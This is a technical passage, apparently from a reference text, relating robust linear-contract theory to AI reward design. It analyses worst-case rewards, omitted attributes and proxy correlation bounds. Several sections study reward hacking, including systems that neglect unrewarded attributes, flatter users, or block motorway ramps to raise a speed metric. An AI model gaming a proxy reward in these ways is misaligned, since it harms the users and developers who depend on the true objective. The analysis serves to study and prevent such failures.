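Carroll's main proof is geometric and starts by plotting payment against output as a curve. An action's average output and average payment are averages of points on this curve, so every possible action lies in the region formed by joining all the points on the curve with straight lines. The agent will accept only points where the average payment is at least V. The worst such point for the principal is normally on the left edge of the region, where the agent earns V from as little output as possible.

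Extending the edge at that point into a straight line gives a new contract. It pays at least as much as the old contract for every output, so the gain the agent can secure from known actions doesn't fall. It also ties the principal's payoff to the agent's at least as favourably as the old contract did in the worst case, so the principal's guarantee can't fall either. If the line pays something for zero output, the principal can remove that fixed amount without changing the agent's choice.

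For the bonus of 4 for reaching 5, the left edge runs from a payment of 0 at output 0 to a payment of 4 at output 5. Extending this edge gives a linear contract that pays the agent 80% of output. The agent could then gain 6 from the known action, and the principal would get at least a quarter of that, 1.5. This is three times what the bonus guarantees, even though the principal now pays twice as much for the known action.

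The proof works only if the range of possible unknown actions is wide enough. Allowing for one extra action is sufficient, provided that action could be anything. If the principal knew that any unknown actions closely resembled the known ones, the result might not hold.

The result also depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal in the example could guarantee a payoff of 8 by charging the agent 8 and handing over the whole output.

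The agent's private benefits must also be limited. If an unknown action might give the agent a private benefit of 8 or more, for instance by letting it steal the output, no contract guarantees the principal anything.

Carroll shows that a linear contract remains optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, provided that this minimum rises at a constant or increasing rate. So the result does not depend on the arguably unrealistic worst cases in which output costs the agent nothing. If the minimum cost also depends on other variables the principal observes, the best contract is a weighted sum of output and those variables, possibly plus a constant. For example, if the principal knows that steady output costs more than erratic output with the same average, the best contract can include a term in output squared.

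### When the principal knows only averages

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) instead consider a principal who knows every action, its cost and the average value of its outcome, but not the probability of each outcome. They prove that a linear contract again gives the best worst-case payoff.

Under a linear contract, the average payment depends only on the average outcome, which protects a principal who knows only averages. In the three-action example, the optimal contract paid 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise, and it left the principal 3.5. Suppose the principal knows only that ordinary work is worth 4 on average and hard work 6. Ordinary work might produce 7 with probability 4/7 and otherwise nothing, while hard work might produce 7 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 1. Under the same contract, the agent would then gain about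 0.71 from ordinary work and only 0.5 from hard work, so it would choose ordinary work and leave the principal about 2.29. A half share would still leave the principal 3.

This assumption seems more natural for a firm that has records of average results. But unlike Carroll's theorem, it gives no protection against actions the firm has never heard of.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the result to an agent who divides effort among several tasks. Each task produces a signal, and the principal knows the average signals for every way of dividing the effort. A linear contract now pays a weighted sum of the signals, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with no negative weights. For any other contract, some contract of this form does at least as well in the worst case.

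To prove this, Zuo first calculates the highest average payment the original contract could make for each choice of effort, over all probabilities consistent with the known averages. At the effort where this maximum exceeds the agent's cost by the most, a flat surface (a plane, if there are two tasks) touches the original payments from above and makes that effort the agent's best choice. If the signals fall only where the surface meets the original contract, both contracts produce the same effort and cost the same. The flat contract does equally well under any other probabilities with the same averages, while the original may do worse. Removing any unnecessary fixed payment from the flat contract leaves a weighted sum of the signals.

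Zuo also considers a team whose members don't know the probabilities. If every member's effort is essential and at least one contract is not a straight line, zero effort by everyone is the only equilibrium that holds under all the possible probabilities. This is a demanding definition of equilibrium, but the result suggests that curved contracts can also cause problems when the agents are uncertain.

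### Choosing the share at random

Carroll compared only contracts that the principal fixes in advance, and left open how well a random choice could do. In *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, Kambhampati (2022) proved that the principal can strictly raise its guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts whenever some optimal linear contract pays the agent a share above zero. The agent sees the chosen share before acting, so this is not an ambiguous contract.

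Randomising the agent's share helps because an unknown action that is harmful at one share may be less harmful at another. If an action costs the agent nothing and produces 5 on average, the principal keeps 3 when the agent's share is 40% and 4.5 when it is 10%. The agent would not have taken the known action for a 10% share anyway.

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, found the best random contract, as did a separate group with whom they later merged their work. The calculation is short. Let e(α) be the average output the agent chooses at share α, so that the principal keeps (1 − α)e(α). As the share rises, the agent's best gain rises at the rate e(α). The area under e from 0 up to any share must therefore be at least V(α), the gain available from the known actions at that share. If the principal makes each share likely in proportion to 1/(1 − α), the factor 1 − α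 cancels and the average payoff is that area divided by a constant. The guarantee is

V(α*)/(−ln(1 − α*)),

where α* is the highest share that the principal might draw, chosen to make this as large as possible.

For the known action that produces 10 and costs 2, α* is about 56% and the guarantee is about 4.39, compared with 3.06 from the best fixed share. Half the draws are below about 34%, and more than a quarter are below 20%, which is too low to make the known action worthwhile for the agent. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantage over a fixed share grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its output. It also shows that replacing every curved contract in a random mixture with a suitable linear one never lowers the guarantee, so randomisation weakens the case for a single fixed share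 but not for linear contracts.

The benefit of randomising depends on timing, as it does with the coin toss that protects an agent from ambiguity. Peng and Tang point out that randomising is useless against an adversary who can choose the unknown actions after seeing the draw. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that if the agent's options depend on physical facts such as production methods, a draw made just before the offer shouldn't affect them. That seems right for a factory, but an agent that starts looking for loopholes once it has seen its contract may be closer to Peng and Tang's adversary.

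### What linearity costs when the principal knows more

A guarantee can be the best available and still be small compared with what a better-informed principal could earn. In their survey, Dütting and colleagues describe a family of examples in which every linear contract earns the principal the same modest amount. Here is a case with three actions, each of which always produces one particular outcome:

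| Action | Worth to principal | Cost to agent | Share needed | Principal keeps with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 90% | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 99% | 1 |

A contract that pays 97.2 for the outcome worth 100 and nothing otherwise leaves the principal 2.8. With n actions and wider gaps between them, the ratio between the best contract and the best linear one approaches n, and it can never exceed n. (The earlier bound of n − 1 was for a share measured from the worst outcome. Here, paying 99% of whatever exceeds 1 would leave the principal 1.99.)

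Dütting and colleagues prove that the ratio also grows no faster than the logarithm of the spread in average outcomes, or of the spread in costs. A large loss therefore requires an unusual combination of many actions, very unequal average outcomes and very unequal costs.

The optimal contract can also be impractical because it may pay the agent less for better outcomes. In one example, it pays about 3.93 for an outcome worth 5, 2.04 for one worth 5.1, and nothing for the best outcome, worth 5.2. A salesperson on those terms could earn more by hiding or cancelling some orders.

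### The principal has to share what it cares about

Carroll's guarantee and the basic result about averages both assume that the principal can pay a share of the outcome it cares about. Kambhampati and colleagues note that their argument still works when the outcome has several parts, y, which the principal together values at v(y), but the payment must then be a share of v(y) rather than of whichever part is easiest to measure.

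Suppose the principal pays 40% of measured output, and the agent has a free action, unknown to the principal, that raises the measurement to 5 while producing nothing. The agent gains 2, as much as from the known action, and the principal loses 2. An action that inflated the measurement more would increase the loss. The proof fails here because it assumes that the principal keeps 3 for every 2 it pays. Carroll's extension to other observed variables doesn't solve this problem, because it still assumes that the principal observes true output and can pay for it.

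Zuo's model does not make this assumption. The principal's benefit depends directly on the agent's effort, but the contract pays only for the signals. Of these models, it is the closest in form to a feature-linear reward.

Suppose an agent works on two tasks. Effort levels a₁ and a₂ cost the agent (a₁² + a₂²)/2 and benefit the principal by 2a₁ + a₂, and each signal equals the corresponding effort on average. If pay is linear in the signals with weights β₁ and β₂, the agent chooses a₁ = β₁ and a₂ = β₂. The best weights for the principal are 1 and 1/2, which leave the principal 1.25 on average after paying the agent, and no other contract has a higher guarantee.

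To choose those weights, the principal must know the cost, the average signals and the benefit of every possible combination of efforts. The signals can be biased, since Zuo allows other known relationships between effort and average signals, subject to mild mathematical conditions. But the principal must already know which behaviours raise a signal without benefiting the principal, and by how much. Zuo's theorem covers uncertainty about how the signals vary around their averages, but not actions the principal has failed to foresee.

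## Whether the property carries over to reward functions

A principal saves money by paying an agent less, but a developer saves none by giving a learner less reward, so ambiguity-proofness needs a slightly different definition in training. A family of rewards is ambiguity-proof if any behaviour that a set of rewards from the family can induce in a learner can also be induced by a single reward in the family. Dütting and colleagues did not apply their theorem to reward functions. The ordering tests and the worked examples about scales and feature weights below are this reference's own derivations, while the formula for a penalised learner and the minimax theorem are established results.

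### Uncertainty about scale

Suppose the reward is αR, where R is a fixed reward and the scale α is uncertain. If R is never negative, the rewards are ordered, just as linear contracts are, and a max-min learner acts as if the smallest α applied.

If the learner has no costs, its best policies are the same for any positive α, however small. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. A larger commission makes a salesperson work harder because they weigh it against the cost of effort, but a learner without costs has no such tradeoff.

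Scale does matter when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Let β be the weight on that penalty (written τ when the penalty first came up). The best policy for a known α is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(αR(x, y)/β).

The ratio α/β sets how hard the learner optimises. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* gives an example in which a model answers a political question with a slanted response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral responses to about 23%. Replacing the values with scores of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. The paper presents this as evidence that a developer should reshape the user's values before training on them. But with only two responses, the new scores are the old ones multiplied by 3, minus 3,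 so cutting β to a third would have the same effect.

Now suppose a max-min learner knows only that α is either 1 or 3. Its behaviour depends on where zero falls on the scale of R:

| Score for slanted response | Score for neutral response | Worst-case α | Share of neutral responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 23% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Between 1 and 3 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 3 | 69% |

In every row the neutral response is one point better. In the first row, all policies have a positive average score, so the smaller scale is worse for the learner. In the last row, no policy has a positive average, so the larger scale is worse. In the middle row, the larger scale is worse for policies that average below zero and the smaller scale is worse for those that average above it, and the best compromise averages exactly zero. Neither scale alone would lead to an even split, but a scale of about 2.2 would.

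This is a problem for learned reward models because human comparisons don't determine where zero is. An ordinary learner ignores a constant added to every score, but a max-min learner may not. The problem is worse with several reward models, because subtracting a large enough constant from one makes that model's score the lowest for every response, and the learner then optimizes only that model. The ordering test is therefore uninformative for learned rewards until the developer fixes a zero point. A natural choice is to give some reference response a score of zero, but then some responses will probably score below zero, and rewards that differ in scale will cross.

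The remedy for contracts was to measure outcomes from the worst one, which adds the same constant to each. This also works for rewards, but when tasks vary in length, the developer must add the constant once per attempt, not at every step. If the bicycle in the earlier example got 2 extra points for every move, it could score more by riding around forever than by arriving.

### Uncertainty about weights

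Developers are probably more often unsure how much different things matter than unsure about scale. In a feature-linear reward θ·φ, this means uncertainty about the weights θ.

If only one weight is uncertain and its feature is never negative, the possible rewards are ordered. For example, if the reward is a quality score minus an unknown penalty per word, a higher penalty never gives a higher reward, so a max-min learner acts as if the highest penalty applied. With two or more free weights, some of the possible rewards cross, meaning that each is higher than the other for some outputs, unless the features always rise and fall in proportion.

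Suppose a user asks a question with two parts, and the developer doesn't know which part the user cares about. Response A answers only the first part, and response B answers only the second. Response C half-answers both but is longer, so it receives a known penalty of 0.4.

| Response | Features | Cost | Reward if weights are (1, 0) | Reward if weights are (0, 1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
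| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A max-min learner that must choose one response picks C, but no single pair of weights ranks C first. With weights w₁ and w₂, A earns w₁, B earns w₂, and C earns their average minus 0.4. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so C always scores at least 0.4 below the better of A and B. Feature-linear rewards with two free weights are therefore not ambiguity-proof for this learner.

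If the learner can randomise, it does better by choosing A or B with equal probability. That earns 0.5 on average under either pair of weights, so the learner no longer chooses C.

The developer has little reason to want C, because any response that only a set of rewards can induce is wasteful by the developer's own measures. Dütting and colleagues cite a result of Hermalin and Katz (1991) that no single contract can induce an action exactly when some mixture of other actions gives every outcome the same probability at a lower total cost. By the same argument, if no weights can induce a response, some mixture of other responses has the same average features at a lower cost.

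Those measures may be incomplete. For example, users may dislike getting a different answer each time they ask, in which case C might be better than tossing a coin. But a reward that scores one response at a time can't represent a preference for consistency, whatever its weights.

Some sets are harmless even in a family whose members cross. If each of the two weights could independently be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the pair (0.2, 0.2) would give the lowest reward for every response, and the learner would act on that pair alone. The set matters in the example because more weight on one part means less on the other. This kind of uncertainty seems more realistic, since developers' doubts are usually about which of two things matters more.

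### Replacing a set with one worst-case reward

Trained policies usually can randomise, and Grand-Clément sets out what this implies for a learner facing a set of rewards. The expected total reward of a policy π is

J(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a),

where μ is the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits state s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less. The total is linear in the reward and also linear in μ. If the set of rewards is closed and bounded and contains every weighted average of its members, the minimax theorem applies:

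max over π of min over r of J(π, r) = min over r of max over π of J(π, r).

Let r* be the reward that solves the right-hand side, which is the reward in the set whose best policy earns the least. If the learner can randomise, the max-min policy is also an optimal policy for r*, so planning for the whole set never leads to behaviour that optimising r* alone would rule out.

A developer with a short list of candidate rewards can use this result too. Including all the candidates' weighted averages doesn't change any policy's worst case, since an average is never below the lowest value averaged. A linear program then finds the max-min policy, and r* is a weighted average of the candidates. If the candidates are feature-linear, so is r*. If they are neural networks, r* is an average of several networks' scores, which a single network of the same design may not be able to reproduce.

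The reduction depends on the uncertainty being about rewards. The expected total is generally not linear in the probabilities of moving between states, so a learner unsure of those probabilities needs stronger assumptions. Grand-Clément proves that when both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain, even finding how badly a fixed policy could do is NP-hard in general.

Training on r* also has a drawback, because r* can have several best policies, and some of them may do badly under other rewards in the set. In the two-part question, r* gives each part a weight of one half, so A, B and every mixture of them score 0.5. The even mixture is a best policy for r*, as the theorem requires, but so is always answering the first part, which earns nothing if the user cares only about the second. A learner trained on r* could end up with either policy, whereas one trained on the set would have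 a reason to choose the even mixture.

Contracts have the same weakness, which theorists usually assume away by letting the agent break ties in the principal's favour. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends the hidden-action model to tasks with many steps. In a single step of the paper's example, one action costs the agent 0.8 and brings a good outcome 90% of the time, while a free action brings it 10% of the time. The smallest payment that induces the costly action is 1 for the good outcome. The agent then gains 0.1 from either action, so an agent that has learned only approximate values might choose wrongly. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also analyse small extra payments, which they call nudging.

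A penalty for moving away from the reference policy removes the ties in r*, because each reward then has only one best policy. Ignoring C, suppose the reference policy answers the first part 90% of the time and the second part 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, the max-min policy still splits evenly. The single reward that produces this even split weights the first part at about 0.39 and the second at about 0.61, which offsets the reference policy's 90/10 split. So the developer can get the max-min policy by training on one reward, but has to solve the max-min problem first to find the right weights.

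The learner may also discover which reward applies. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but the learner doesn't know which one pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin at every step earns a total of 5. If the learner sees its rewards, it can try one action, learn which one pays, and earn 9.5 on average. Seeing the rewards wouldn't help if the set also contained the averages of the two, because the worst case would then be a reward of one half for either action, leaving nothing to discover. Reinforcement learning works by showing the learner its rewards, so a developer who picks one of several rewards and sticks to it can't count on keeping the learner uncertain.

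### Whom the property protects

Ambiguity-proofness protects the agent, whereas a developer worries that the learner will do well on a reward that turns out to be wrong. A developer may therefore want candidate rewards that cross, which an ambiguity-proof family can't provide. If several rewards are plausible, training a policy to do well under the worst of them is a way to avoid relying on any one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies in this way. The set of candidates is useful when its rewards cross. Suppose one reward overrates flattery and another overrates length. A policy that relies on flattery will do poorly under the second, and one that relies on length will do poorly under the first. If the candidates were all multiples of the reward that overrates flattery, the learner would flatter under every one of them, so an ordered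 set is no better as a hedge than a single reward.

The developer also has to make the learner cautious, because ordinary learners maximise expected reward and aren't averse to ambiguity. Suppose a developer scores responses to the two-part question with weights (1, 0) or (0, 1), chosen at random with equal probability and not revealed to the learner. On average A and B earn 0.5 and C earns 0.1, the same as under equal weights. An expected-reward learner treats any such random choice of rewards as their average, whether or not the family is ordered, so the developer has no caution to exploit and no protection against the worst case.

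The usual penalty for leaving the reference policy complicates this a little. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising expected reward minus such a penalty gives the same policy as max-min training over a particular set of altered rewards. In the political example, with β = 1 and scores of 2 for the neutral response and 1 for the slanted one, the worst alteration takes about 0.84 from the neutral response and adds about 0.16 to the slanted one. Both then score about 1.16, so any mix of the two earns the same average reward. The optimal policy is guaranteed to earn at least about 1.16 on average under every reward in the set.

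So a learner trained in the standard way has a kind of built-in caution. But β and the reference policy determine the set of altered rewards it guards against, not what the developer knows about how the reward might be wrong. The set is also unusual because an alteration that lowers the reward for some responses must raise it for others. The worst-case reward here scores all responses equally, so training on it without the penalty would give the learner no reason to prefer the neutral response.

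### Published contract models of AI systems

The theorem about linear contracts applies most directly where an AI service earns money. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a client who pays an agent a share α of the value of an answer's accuracy. The agent privately chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to generate, and accuracy rises towards a ceiling as it generates more. If only one model is worth using, the agent starts work once its share passes a threshold, and the best share for the client is the square root of that threshold. If the threshold is 4%, for example, the client should pay 20%, which leaves it with 64% of the value of an answer at the ceiling. With two models, a larger share can also lead the agent to use the better one. In simulations based on real models' accuracy, a client and an agent that both learned by trial and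 error settled close to the predicted contracts.

Accuracy is never negative, so this family of contracts is ambiguity-proof. But the agent in the model maximises expected profit, which means the client couldn't have gained from ambiguity anyway. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends the assumption that AI agents maximise payment minus cost, but acknowledges that this assumption partly conflates the agents with the companies that provide them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it, and treats whether the policy can respond as something to measure.

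Even where linear contracts rule out gains from ambiguity, a principal can profit from an agent's mistakes in other ways. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that maximises its expected payment but is wrong about how its actions change the world. The principal knows the actual effects and looks for the cheapest payments that will seem attractive to the agent. Over 20 small, randomly generated problems, the principal on average promised more when the agent's beliefs were wrong but paid less and ended up better off, while the agent earned less than it expected.

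An overconfident agent can lose on average under a linear contract, even when the contract is unambiguous. Suppose a task costs the agent 0.4 and produces an outcome worth 1 half the time, but the agent believes it succeeds 80% of the time. The agent would accept a half share because it expects to receive 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which just covers its cost. It actually receives 0.25 on average, so it loses 0.15. An agent with accurate beliefs would have required an 80% share.

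Yılmaz and colleagues' setting is a poor model of AI training because it assumes a well-informed principal, whereas the main concern in training is that the developer doesn't know what to reward. Their principal knows the true dynamics and the agent's costs, and has a list of models that the agent might be using. Yılmaz and colleagues don't yet have theoretical guarantees for how well the principal learns which model the agent is using.

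*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* comes closer to training, because its agent is the language model itself. The principal knows the value of each response to the user and may choose any reward between 0 and a cap B. The best reward is B for every response worth more than some threshold and 0 for every response worth less. This follows from the formula for the penalised policy. Raising the reward for one response takes probability from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, which helps only if that response is worth more than the current average. So the principal should raise the reward to B if the response is worth more than that average and lower it to 0 if it is worth less.

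The best reward in this model is therefore not linear in the user's values. For example, suppose a reference policy gives three responses, worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Let β be 1 and the reward cap be 3. A linear reward that uses the whole range scores the responses 0, 1.5 and 3, and the trained policy is worth 1.36 to the user on average. The threshold reward scores them 0, 0 and 3 and raises the average to 1.48.

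The paper's experiments use a smoothed version of the threshold to steer models as they generate text. In one setting, the average score was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with an existing method and 3.33 when that method used the reshaped reward. The reward model that guided the steering also produced these scores, so they mainly show that the method raises the proxy reward. GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated responses generated with the reshaped reward at least as good as those from methods without reshaping about 67% of the time.

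The theorem behind the method assumes that the user's values are known. If those values are wrong, the method may lose its advantage over a linear reward. Suppose the response scored as worth 2 in the example is really worth nothing. The policy trained on the linear reward is then worth 0.34 on average, the one trained on the threshold reward 0.10, and the reference policy 0.30. If instead the middle response is worth nothing, the threshold reward does better, at 1.38 against 1.02. Neither reward is safer in general, but the threshold reward does worse when the error is in the highest score.

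## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward

A feature-linear reward θ·φ comes with one real guarantee, which helps a developer who knows the right features but not the right weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train learners by imitation. Let f(π) be the average discounted total of each feature under policy π. The policy's value is then θ·f(π), so for any two policies

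|θ·f(π₁) − θ·f(π₂)| ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖f(π₁) − f(π₂)‖.

If two policies' expected features differ by at most ε, their values differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most 1. Suppose a self-driving car's totals for speed and hard braking differ from a careful driver's by 0.03 and 0.04. The distance between the two sets of totals is 0.05, so the car's value is at most 0.05 below the driver's, whichever weights within that limit are right.

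Maximising a reward with slightly wrong weights is also fairly safe. Suppose the weights are within δ of the right ones, and any two policies' expected features differ by at most D. Correcting the weights changes the difference in value between two policies by at most δD, so the true value of the policy that was best under the wrong weights is within δD of the true best.

Both guarantees fail if a feature such as courtesy is missing, because two policies with identical speed and braking can differ in value by as much as courtesy can vary. The learned features in a neural reward model's last layer don't solve this unless the true reward is a weighted sum of them.

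### What happens to anything the reward omits

Suppose a system splits 10 units of effort between quality q and safety s, and the true value of the result is ln(1 + q) + ln(1 + s). Each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before.

| Reward | Split that maximises it (q, s) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + q) + ln(1 + s) | 5, 5 | 3.58 |
| q | 10, 0 | 2.40 |
| q², or ln(1 + q) | 10, 0 | 2.40 |
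| q + 1.1s | 0, 10 | 2.40 |
| ln(1 + q) + 1.1 ln(1 + s) | 4.7, 5.3 | 3.58 |
| q, capped at 5 | Any split with q of at least 5 | 2.40 to 3.58 |

If the reward depends only on quality and increases with it, it is highest when q is 10, whether it is linear or curved. Adding safety as a feature, as in q + 1.1s, still leads to an extreme because a weighted sum of raw amounts has no diminishing returns. With the logarithms as features, the same 10% error in a weight does almost no harm. Capping the reward removes the incentive to go beyond 5 units of quality, but gives the system no incentive to put the rest into safety.

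*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs. A robot maximises a reward that depends on only some of these attributes. If that reward is continuous and strictly increasing, and the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still increase its reward by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

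This may do little harm, since the omitted attributes may not matter much. A second theorem gives the conditions under which every such reward eventually leads to arbitrarily low true value. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do harm. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. If the true value in the example were q + s, rewarding quality alone would do no harm, because the total would stay at 10. The theorem therefore depends on curvature in what people want or in the resource limits, not in the reward.

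Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is linear, the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers' reward is also linear but includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, the true value is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the reward instead gives about 7.1 for each of the two rewarded attributes and zero for the others, for a total of 14.1.

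Optimising an imperfect reward may help at first and do harm only later. Starting from 2 units of quality and 8 of safety, a system that maximises quality first raises the true value from 3.30 to 3.58. The true value then falls, returning to 3.30 when quality reaches 8 and ending at 2.40. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the reward can avoid the decline by always rewarding whichever attributes currently add most to the true value per unit of resources. In the example, the person would reward quality until it reached 5 and then stop. This works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the system might do anything that raises its reward, however wasteful, switching it off at once gives the best worst-case outcome. A system that left all the attributes omitted from the reward unchanged would also be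 safe, but someone would have to build that in without a list of those attributes.

### Effort that nobody measures

Economists have known about a similar problem for decades. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that when pay depends on one task, agents shift effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. A strong incentive for the measurable task can therefore be worse than a flat wage. Carroll's linear contract avoids this problem only because it gives the agent a share of everything the principal values.

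*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) restates the result for AI. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns to each. It has partly absorbed the principal's aims, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives its behaviour instead. If dimension i is worth wᵢ to the principal and has reward weight rᵢ, the agent behaves as if the dimension's weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. If the evaluation doesn't cover the dimension, rᵢ is 0 and the weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ.

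In the 10-unit example, suppose every weight is 1 and the evaluation covers only quality. With λ at 0.5, the agent acts as if safety mattered half as much as quality. It chooses 7 units of quality and 3 of safety, for a true value of 3.47. With λ at 0.8, it chooses 9 and 1, for a true value of 3.00. An agent that shares some of the principal's aims loses much less value than one that follows the reward alone.

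Wang and Huang's proof also covers curved rewards. They replace the weights with slopes at the chosen outcome, and the result then holds locally. Wrong weights on measured dimensions also distort effort. For example, if raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward will overweight user satisfaction, and Wang and Huang's model then predicts flattery.

They make the stronger claim that any evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality itself must cause distortion. One objection is that a single model could judge a whole piece of work. They reply that a single score has only one dimension, so it must lose nearly everything. That seems wrong, because the score ln(1 + q) + ln(1 + s) is a single number and maximising it gives the ideal split. Their proof works only if some dimensions have no effect on the score.

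The same doubt applies to their theorem about AI agents that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts and developers write five checks per tool, 10 tools need 55 checks and get 50, while 100 tools need 5,050 and get 500. Coverage therefore tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows without bound, but counting gaps can't establish that because it treats trivial and serious gaps alike.

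### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, one reward ranks the first strictly higher and the other ranks the second strictly higher. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable. A developer might hope for an unhackable proxy, which can be incomplete but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

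One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any increase in this proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true reward can't fall.

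This second proxy also fails if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average of 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks this policy higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of rewards is hackable, meaning that some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, even for a neural reward model, so each reward has a fixed direction in which changes in behaviour raise it fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ even slightly, a small change in behaviour is enough to raise one and lower the other. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The same holds among policies that are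 nearly optimal for the proxy, and among policies that are nearly deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If three policies clean the same room never, half the time and always, a reward can only favour more cleaning, favour less or be constant, so no partial proxy exists.

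The same paper extends the theory to a learner that has the right reward but plans with a wrong model of how the world responds. Expected reward isn't linear in that model's probabilities, so the original proof no longer works. But expected reward is still a smooth function of the policy, and wherever the true model and the learner's model disagree about which small policy changes help, the learner will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. The impossibility result for rewards follows as a special case, so it depends less on linearity than the first proof suggested. For a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward don't guarantee a safe world model.

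Calling a proxy hackable is a weak criticism, though, since nearly every proxy is. A single wrongly ordered pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the learner is to find it. So does excellent behaviour that scores badly. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, which would make its reward hackable without posing any danger. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

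### Correlation under a reference policy

A weaker assumption is that the proxy tracks the true reward only under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. But automated cars can raise average speed by blocking a motorway's on-ramps, which leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

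Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. To compute it, divide how often the new policy does each thing by how often the reference policy does it, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, as the feature-matching bound does, to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain.

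Suppose the proxy scores half of the reference policy's responses +1 and the other half −1, and training removes the lower-scoring half. The proxy gain and χ² are then both 1. If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which trains a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, proves a sharper bound that here equals the exact gain of 0.8 standard deviations.

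A weakly correlated proxy offers almost no protection, even though the factor 1/r grows as the correlation r falls. For a given χ², the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², and the original bound is positive only if training achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This fraction is 60% for a correlation of 0.8, 87% for 0.5 and 99.5% for 0.1. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case in which some policy would improve both rewards but the bound is never positive. A developer can therefore use the bound to avoid reward hacking, but can't rely on it to find an improvement.

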